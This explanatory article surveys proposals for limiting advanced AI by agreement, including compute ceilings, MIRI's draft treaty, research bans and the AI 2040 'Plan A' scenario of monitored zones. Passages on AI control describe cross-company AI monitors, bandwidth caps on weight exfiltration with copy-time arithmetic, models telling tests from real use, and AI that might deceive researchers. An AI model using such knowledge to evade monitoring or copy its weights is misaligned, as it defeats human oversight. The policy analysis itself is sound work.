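# Limiting the capabilities of advanced AI by agreement: ceilings, monitored zones, bans on self-improvement and limits on persuasion

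## What limiting AI capabilities means

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have governments, or the companies that build it, agree to limit its capabilities. Some would cap the computing power that goes into any one system. Others would forbid AI systems to build their own successors, keep the most capable systems inside inspected sites, or bar their use for persuading people. Much of the concern behind these proposals is that AI could advance too quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes three dangers of a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever held the lead could escape the checks that states, companies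 and branches of government place on one another. The same acceleration could also bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so limits could delay those cures.

### Where a model's capabilities come from

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers set the weights by training: the network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This cycle repeats across a vast body of text, images or code. Developers do not program the resulting skills directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

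Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest ingredient to count. The largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10^26 operations, according to a blog summary of the same assessment, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. Because chips differ in speed, policy proposals often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

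As methods and data improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. This is called algorithmic progress, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of its rate from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Under a rule that fixes the amount of compute, a developer can still use this progress to match last year's model with fewer chips or to train a better model on the same chips.

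Training produces a file of weights. Running the trained model, called inference, means loading that file and using it to process a request. Training has to process trillions of words within months and correct the weights along the way, whereas a reply to one user involves perhaps a few thousand words and no corrections. Inference takes so much less computation that the minimum number of chips depends more on memory than on speed. The weights of the top openly downloadable models take up about one terabyte, by Barnett's figures, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen chips can hold a model that may have taken 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

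That asymmetry makes training far easier to police than inference, because a large training run needs a large site and a running model does not. It also means that a developer can run a great many copies of a model as soon as training ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research group's analysis of self-improving AI, estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Using more computing power during inference can also make a model more capable. Recent "reasoning" systems use it to work through intermediate steps before they answer, and much of the latest progress in mathematics, coding and science has come that way, with no change in the size of the original training run.

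### Good's argument and a model of the loop

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic case for runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers now use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and "recursive self-improvement" to mean the loop in which AI systems build more capable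 successors, which do the same, with little human input.

The step from "a better machine" to an explosion needs one more premise. A machine that is twice as good at research will still slow down if the next improvement is three times as hard to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts this in the form of an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

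A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work a given stock of chips can deliver. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort adds at any one time, given that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). Whether growth speeds up or slows down then depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises over time. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

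Forethought illustrates the fading and accelerating cases with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the previous one in the fading case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
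|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers triples, r is about 0.63 and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. When the number grows by half, r is about 1.7, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings together take no more than eight months.

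Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency in month eight, which nobody expects. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinity to the assumption that improvement is continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the rounds, settle at a fast exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and finally level off. Improvement can still be quick in the fading case. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, Forethought calculates a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year.

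Nobody knows the value of r for AI research. The best data come from the open-source chess program Stockfish, for which Epoch AI estimates an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch's median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a later work that Chan and colleagues rely on, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though for two of the three the plausible range extends below 1. If the averages held and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

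Several constraints could slow or prevent this feedback loop. New ideas need testing on chips, long training runs take months no matter who designs them, some domains offer no quick way to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a few tasks may be hard to automate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, expect such constraints or diminishing returns to prevent any rapid escape from human control. Compute is the constraint that matters most for limiting AI capabilities. The historical estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing fast, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if the stock of compute were fixed or growing slowly. (They also list factors missing from the estimates that would raise r, such as gains made after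 the main training run.) A cap on chips might therefore weaken the loop directly, as well as restricting the size of models, but by how much is unknown.

### How much of the research AI does

The growth model describes AI that builds its successors unaided. Short of that point, human hours remain in the loop and hold it back.

AI that helps human researchers makes them more productive, but people still choose the questions and judge the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this stage inside the company, where staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots into their editors and later used agents that write and edit entire files. Once AI does most of the research, the work left to people limits how fast it can go. If AI completes nine-tenths of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the last tenth, research runs ten times as fast, and adding more copies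 of the AI doesn't speed it up further. Any further acceleration has to come from reducing the human share.

Once AI can do research without any human contribution, running more copies adds more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million, with a tenfold uncertainty in either direction. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens (word fragments) the company can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that correspond to a day of expert research. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought cautions that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

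Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for this whole range, from AI that does a small part of the work to AI that does all of it. A legal ban needs a more precise boundary, because AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling limits an input to AI development or a capability of the resulting model. The usual input is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as approval, monitoring or prohibition. To enforce a ceiling on compute, inspectors would have to find every large cluster of chips and establish how many operations each training run used. A ceiling on capability would require trustworthy test results for every strong model, including unreleased ones, and these are harder to get as models increasingly distinguish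 tests from real use.

Banning a process forbids one way of raising capability, in this case recursive self-improvement, without capping the level of capability itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that many specialised tools spread across a research operation could produce the same loop as the popular image of a single machine rewriting its own code. An enforcer would therefore have to monitor inference as well as training to see what work AI systems do inside a developer. It would also have to judge how much of each advance came from people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports no consensus even on which signals should trigger closer monitoring.

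Confinement allows advanced AI only in certain places. A monitored zone is a data centre or industrial area where such AI may operate under inspection by other parties. Inspectors would have to watch its boundary for chips being taken out and for copied weights, which fit on a single disk. They would also need to be confident that no party is developing AI in secret elsewhere, because a zone achieves little if one party runs such a covert project.

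Restrictions on use have the least to do with hardware. A rule against AI persuasion could allow a model to draft a contract but forbid the same model from trying to change a voter's opinions. The enforcer would have to examine conversations, or the instructions and training goals behind them, wherever a small cluster can run a capable model. Instructions alone may not reveal manipulation, since Drexler observes that optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

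Designers of agreements often combine these limits because one tends to fail without another. Algorithmic progress gradually weakens a compute ceiling, so Barnett pairs the ceiling with restrictions on research. Rules that track human researchers become much less effective if AI can do the research.

### Required measures, enforcement and stability

Required measures are what the parties would have to count, build, close or inspect before a limit took effect. For a training ceiling, Barnett's list includes moving all but small clusters into monitored data centres, fitting tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms, and tracking the production of new chips. A limit fails on required measures if the technology for them does not exist or if the parties would never accept the cost and the intrusion.

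Enforcement concerns who could detect a breach and what they could do about it. A national regulator can enter a building, impose a fine or revoke a licence. Rival states usually have no such authority over them. Barnett argues that each state must expect others to discover a violation and respond, with military force in the extreme case.

A limit is stable if it would last as interests and technology change. Stability depends partly on breakout time, the time between a party's decision to abandon the limits and its reaching a decisive capability. If that time is short, the others have little chance to react. Compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates during a slowdown and would speed up a race if the limits ended, adds to the temptation to leave. A relaxation condition, which lets the parties raise or remove the limit once they meet it, gives them a reason to wait. Some damage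 would remain even if the parties renewed the agreement. Barnett classes tampering with chip monitors as reversible, but considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to undo, since no one can prove that every copy of the weights is gone.

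## A global ceiling on training and research

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ceiling comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose staff consider catastrophe the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. Barnett, a co-author, takes this agreement as the model for later work on how states could lose the ability to restrain AI.

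The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that in advance, the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and an accuser does not have to prove intent.

### Two earlier proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, had already proposed banning systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulating those above 10^21. Signatories would have had to prohibit possession and use as well as development, which on a plain reading would have taken GPT-4 out of service. States would report their own chips and, after signing, negotiate the creation of an agency to check them. The treaty placed no limits on research. If better methods made smaller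 runs dangerous, the parties would lower the threshold at a yearly conference, and the agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts from the kind of system to avoid. He argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much oversight), generality (handling tasks the developer did not train for) and intelligence (matching human experts). A self-driving car is autonomous and the protein-folding program AlphaFold is expert, but both are narrow. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert.

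Aguirre wants nobody to build a system with all three traits until people can control it, but his rules would not ban such systems outright. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training. Before release, it would need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. It would also face strict liability, paying for harm whether or not anyone proves fault, which Aguirre expects to deter most companies. Under his definitions, the leading agents of late 2026, which can finish a day's software work alone, would probably already need such approval.

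Aguirre proposes an outright ban starting at 10^27 operations for training, or 10^20 operations a second for running a system, which is roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that explains the caps, he calls compute a blunt tool that is unlikely to stop dangerously powerful general AI unless the limit is quite low. MIRI's draft sets a limit a thousand times lower than his.

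### Who would decide

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, acting only by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council, led by a Director-General, would maintain the definitions and thresholds and coordinate inspections.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same thresholds but a fifteen-member council that decided most matters by majority. It comes from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two-member council reflects the distribution of power, but it also gives each of the two states most likely to cheat a veto over the response. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, needs the council's consensus, so either state could block an inspection of its own territory. The consensus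 rule also makes it hard to loosen or tighten the limits. The Director-General can tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both members approve it.

To compensate, the draft lets the two powers use their own intelligence services to check on each other and act alone if they find something. Penalties start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a state with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, whether or not the target had signed. The council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so an attacker with a seat could veto a finding against itself.

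### What the ceiling would stop

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report it in advance and open its code and data to supervised inspection. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, must then approve it in writing. Either can refuse, which would let each country block the other's commercial projects. (In the earlier version, thirty days of silence from the agency counted as approval.) Runs in this range may use only techniques on an official whitelist, and the technical body can pause one that shows worrying capabilities. Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission. The technical body may grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing, even above the ceiling.

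The paper compares these figures with models in use in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A ceiling of 10^24 would have ruled out all three, even though they were trained with relatively little compute. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement counts about 30 models above 10^25, starting with GPT-4. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the limit. Many specialised systems would fall well below the ceiling. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which puts it far below even the monitoring threshold.

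Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training compute because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because later models will achieve more with the same compute. They would have preferred to cap capability directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Unlike Miotti's treaty, the draft allows models that predate the agreement, because many are already on the internet and no government could recall them. It limits how far anyone may improve these models by counting any further training as post-training and capping it at 10^23 operations.

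### Why sixteen chips

A ceiling on total operations does little if a developer can run chips unmonitored, so Article V requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10^16, and a run of 10^22 operations takes a little over seven days. The cluster completes about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so it would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. The assumed speed is optimistic because it requires calculating with 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's usual 16-bit peak, and keeping the chips at half of that higher peak. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same cluster would need 18 days to reach 10^22 and five years to reach 10^24.

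The authors make the same calculation for other sizes and set a date by which governments should have found each kind of cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
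| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Except for the very largest clusters, each date falls at about the time when a cluster of that size could first finish a forbidden run. (Article V itself is stricter than this timetable, and gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate everything above sixteen chips.)

A limit of 100 chips would let an unmonitored group exceed the ceiling in four months. A much lower limit would cover hobbyists and small laboratories, and governments would struggle to enforce it. The authors think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They therefore doubt anyone can fully enforce a limit of 16, but they chose it because a cheat who stays under it would need two years to exceed the ceiling.

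The limit protects the monitored band less well. An undeclared cluster of sixteen chips can cross 10^22 in a week and then train for months within the band without the legally required approval. The limit is least effective at enforcing the cap on post-training, which such a cluster could exceed in about ten weeks. Training a model takes more memory than running it, so the largest open models would be hard to post-train on sixteen chips, but smaller ones would fit. Halving the limit to eight chips, an option mentioned in the paper, would only increase the time needed to exceed the cap from ten weeks to twenty.

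### Limits on research

Miotti proposed to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved. Scher and colleagues doubt that this can work for long. They cite an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, the low end of Barnett's range. At that rate, one year of progress would bring a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 under the ceiling. The clusters that inspectors must find would shrink just as fast, until inspectors had to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible.

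Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary gains. Inspectors might get no warning of a comparable discovery during the halt, and an approach other than deep learning might hardly need specialised chips.

Article VIII therefore restricts research in four fields:

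- better ways of training general-purpose AI
- methods for spreading a training run across many small sites or otherwise evading the thresholds
- the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would class each restricted activity as either controlled, which means governments monitor and report it, or prohibited. Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

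That last condition is hard to apply because methods often find uses beyond their original purpose. The transformer began as a technique for machine translation, and a regulator in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as an application. The text is also unclear about gains that don't change a model's weights. The article refers to training methods, the commentary adds inference methods, and the definitions exclude prompting. The draft relies mainly on the technical body to watch for such gains and adjust the thresholds.

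Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on this draft, lists 28 ways of checking compliance. The authors acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The case for restricting it here is strong if the aim is a halt of many years, because a ceiling on compute alone would lose its effect within a few. The ceiling might be enough for a pause of some months.

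### Stopping before AI can do the research

The agreement restricts training but leaves people largely free to run existing models. This is safe only if those models cannot do great harm, including by designing their successors. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that current systems did not obviously have that ability, and they want the halt to begin before any system gains it.

Part of their reason is that inspectors can distinguish training from inference fairly well. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables alone can prevent it. Distinguishing a permitted request from forbidden AI research is much harder, because both are inference. A model that does research could also find the efficiency gains that Article VIII is meant to prevent.

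Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it falls short of full automation but can substantially aid the development of a directly harmful model. He expects the temptation to build such a model to be especially strong because its danger is less apparent.

By that measure, the premise probably no longer holds for the models of late 2026, since AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. It holds only in the narrower sense that no known system runs the whole process without people. That does little to protect the agreement, because AI that merely speeds up human researchers already helps to weaken a ceiling fixed in operations.

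A halt signed now would need to police inference from the first day. Barnett describes two ways to do this: detecting forbidden work on the chips, or allowing the chips to run only approved models. Either would require inspecting much smaller clusters. Thirteen H100s can hold one of the best openly downloadable models, so a cluster that the draft exempts could run it continuously. Article VII allows inspectors to switch off hardware whose use they cannot verify, but doing so widely would remove much of the agreement's benefit to its members.

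When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper in conference proceedings in July, the abstract still described the plan as technically sufficient "if implemented today". That claim was defensible for the models of August 2025. For the models of December 2026, it depends on monitoring inference, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

### The risk of authoritarian misuse

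A repressive government would welcome the power to find every cluster, read training code and follow researchers from job to job. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that the present course is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications, and that multilateral control, a narrow mandate and transparency could contain the new powers.

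The comparison is persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon. It is weaker if superintelligence is far off, or if several rivals reach it together, because the surveillance would begin immediately and the danger it is meant to prevent might never arise.

The promised safeguards are also weak in the articles themselves. Multilateral control consists of a council of two governments, one of them a one-party state. The powers over research extend to teaching, and the technical body can change their scope. Its test results are secret by default. A researcher can ask for a ruling on what the restrictions cover but cannot appeal to an independent tribunal. The researcher's own government may supervise interviews to prevent misconduct, but this does little to protect someone who fears that government. Whistleblowers get the strongest protection, since members must offer them asylum and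 secrecy contracts cannot bind them.

The paper makes a reasonable case that a halt could be the lesser danger, but its text does little to guard against the danger a halt would create. Adding a court of appeal and restoring the wider council from the earlier version would be obvious repairs, though the wider council would make it harder to get the United States and China to sign.

Aguirre's plan is less intrusive because his cap is much higher. It affects only large clusters, and he says oversight could rely on usage reports from the chips, with no access to models or data. He still expects protests about privacy and acknowledges that national control of this kind looks much like nationalising computation.

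### The path to adoption

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which the two powers reach an agreement in stages. They would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the ceiling and test the inspection methods on each other. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps, and other countries could join along the way.

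MIRI suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could quickly produce the political will. Without either, the sequence conflicts with the wish to stop before AI can automate research. According to the draft's notes, the 1991 START I nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation.

### Lifting the limits

The agreement has no end date. The paper suggests several conditions for relaxing it: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend) with years of success behind it, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions appears in the fifteen draft articles, which let Washington and Beijing loosen the limits for any reason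 if both agree.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a condition for relaxing the ceiling should track the real level of risk, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it on paper, and that governments should be able to tell without dispute when they have met it. He argues that governments will hesitate to let expert consensus decide, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from a panel of scientists, or may be more or less cautious. He recommends a fixed initial period, at the end of which a new organisation, founded at the start, would specify the conditions. This postpones the argument over conditions but gives the parties a date to plan around.

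Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long and members must be able to respond to an outsider who is catching up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice. It also requires the departing state to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and leaves that state open to attack if it pursues superintelligence. These terms make a departure safer for everyone else, but a government that dislikes them may prefer to cheat secretly or never join.

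Scher and colleagues say it is uncertain how long the halt needs to be, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially or might not be enough, but leaders can always shorten a halt designed to be long. They reject the idea that AI could soon do the alignment research itself, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given the task.

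Their argument for preparing for a long halt is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their conditions for ending one. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, which the agreement forbids. Researchers could spend decades building a track record on existing models without learning whether their methods work on much stronger ones. The monitored project they suggest could test that, but they list its creation among the conditions for lifting the limits, and the articles contain no rules for it.

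Cheating also gets easier as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which every party complies but the stock of chips keeps growing. In one example, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 once it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Article VI partly addresses this by letting the council cap yearly chip production at enough for replacement and modest growth. A halt lasting decades would almost certainly need that cap, but the draft leaves it optional and subject to both vetoes. The authors admit that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

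## Growth confined to monitored zones

MIRI's draft would hold AI near its present level until people know how to go further safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would instead let AI and the industry built on it keep growing, but only in places that rival governments can inspect. The project is an American nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

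The scenario is built around a recommendation called Plan A, and its authors do not forecast that governments will adopt it. Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its six listed authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that American leaders in it always choose well, while other governments behave realistically and cheat when it benefits them. Everything after the deal, from growth rates to the price of a robot permit, is the authors' estimate of what would follow. They call the method "scenario scrutiny", which Lawfare describes as testing a policy by spelling out how it might work in practice.

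### From counting chips to a shared ceiling

The deal starts with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating existing ones, and moving both into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Alexander considers control of new chips the easy part, because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. Those factories would ship only to licensed buyers, and both countries would send inspectors to check.

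In the scenario, this begins in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's close reading of the text, reports that companies with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year the accounts cover everyone who owns more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. By then each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. All new training stops during that year, while existing models keep running on hardware fitted with devices that would detect a training run. Most other countries then join, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

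A cluster of 2,800 chips is 175 times the size that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and by MIRI's arithmetic it could pass the draft's ceiling in about four days. Plan A can tolerate larger gaps in monitoring because the legal projects keep advancing. A small covert project that trained a model of 2029 quality in 2033 would only have built what everyone already has, but under a halt the same project could take the lead.

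Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models and sell them around the world, but they train and run them in monitored data centres. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. National regulators judge each developer's safety case, and governments negotiate when their regulators disagree. The Consortium also wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research, so that customers cannot use them to restart the race.

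Plan A raises the ceiling gradually, so that each new model resembles ones that researchers have already studied. This reduces the danger from the forecasting problem that led Scher and colleagues to cap compute instead of capability, but does not solve that problem.

Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets training compute keep growing. Regulators hold back algorithmic progress so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. The stated reason is that a government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a method once it has spread. The drawback is a large compute overhang, so the deal makes new data centres easy for the other side to destroy if the agreement collapses.

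### The pause and the handover

In the scenario, AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field in 2035, and the ceiling stops rising. Expert-level systems then spend about five years on alignment research and also do most of the world's other work. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers could do it in a few years, if they thought a hundred times faster than humans and did not deceive humans.

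MIRI rejects AI-led alignment research partly because that condition is hard to meet. Plan A relies at first on control, meaning precautions that should hold even if an AI system has harmful goals. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each system's actions and report anything suspicious to people. Guards search staff for storage devices, and the network links are too slow to carry the weights out. People use the work of these contained systems to build more trustworthy ones, which then do the harder research. Alexander expects such precautions to work on expert-level AI but fail on superintelligence, so the plan pauses before superintelligence.

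He also says that copying the weights out over the network would take decades, but that depends on how large the models are. The plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, the best openly downloadable models of today, at about one terabyte, could be copied out in twelve days. The weights would have to fill some 600 terabytes for copying to take twenty years. Smaller models would rely on a second rule, which puts everything that leaves the site on public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something harmless.

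If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the scenario, the research succeeds. Around 2040, people give AI systems the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to set policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that speed is for the story's convenience, and he would accept waiting until 2100 if the trusted systems advised it. After the handover, the plan is no longer reversible, because people could not shut everything down.

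### Zones, robots and permits

Long before the handover, expert-level AI would transform industry. Factories run by AI can build robots, which build more factories. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 and by more than 80% a year after that. The authors see two dangers in such growth: one country could outgrow the other and overpower it, and someone could use the same technology to make biological weapons.

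The Consortium therefore confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, where members monitor factories much as they monitor data centres. It also caps the number of robots and the amount of computing power in each country.

Alexander's example of what the caps are meant to prevent is AI-run industry growing by 150% a year in the American zones and by 100% in the Chinese ones. American output would multiply by 2.5 each year and Chinese output by 2, so the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a quarter annually. The last column starts instead from the scenario's division of robots and compute, which gives the United States 35% of the world total and China 20%.

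| Years | American output | Chinese output | Ratio from an equal start | Ratio from 35 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 98 | 32 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 1,024 | 9.3 | 16.3 |

At ordinary growth rates of 3% and 2%, the ratio between the two sides would shift by only a tenth in ten years. At the speeds in the example, a rival that was equal when the agreement was signed would be one-ninth the other side's size within the decade, and it would have reason to attack before then. If both sides grow at the same capped rate, the ratio doesn't change.

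The scenario's text caps growth in the production of robots and compute at fourfold a year, but the summary published by 80,000 Hours gives the cap as one doubling a year. The scenario's compute totals fit the first figure from 2029 to 2032 and the second from 2032 to 2034. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute in 2029, the total that year is 280 million. If the American cap of 5 billion in 2032 is 35% of the total, the world then has about 14 billion, which means growth of almost fourfold a year. Getting from there to the 2034 total of 60 billion takes only one doubling a year.

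Companies need a permit for each robot and can trade permits among themselves, as power stations do under some pollution laws. In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and demand pushes the price of a permit to about $200,000. At that price, all 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion. Most of the permit revenue goes to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $45,000 a year and would cost roughly $12 trillion. The dividend is the plan's answer to mass unemployment, since few Americans still have paid work by the late 2030s.

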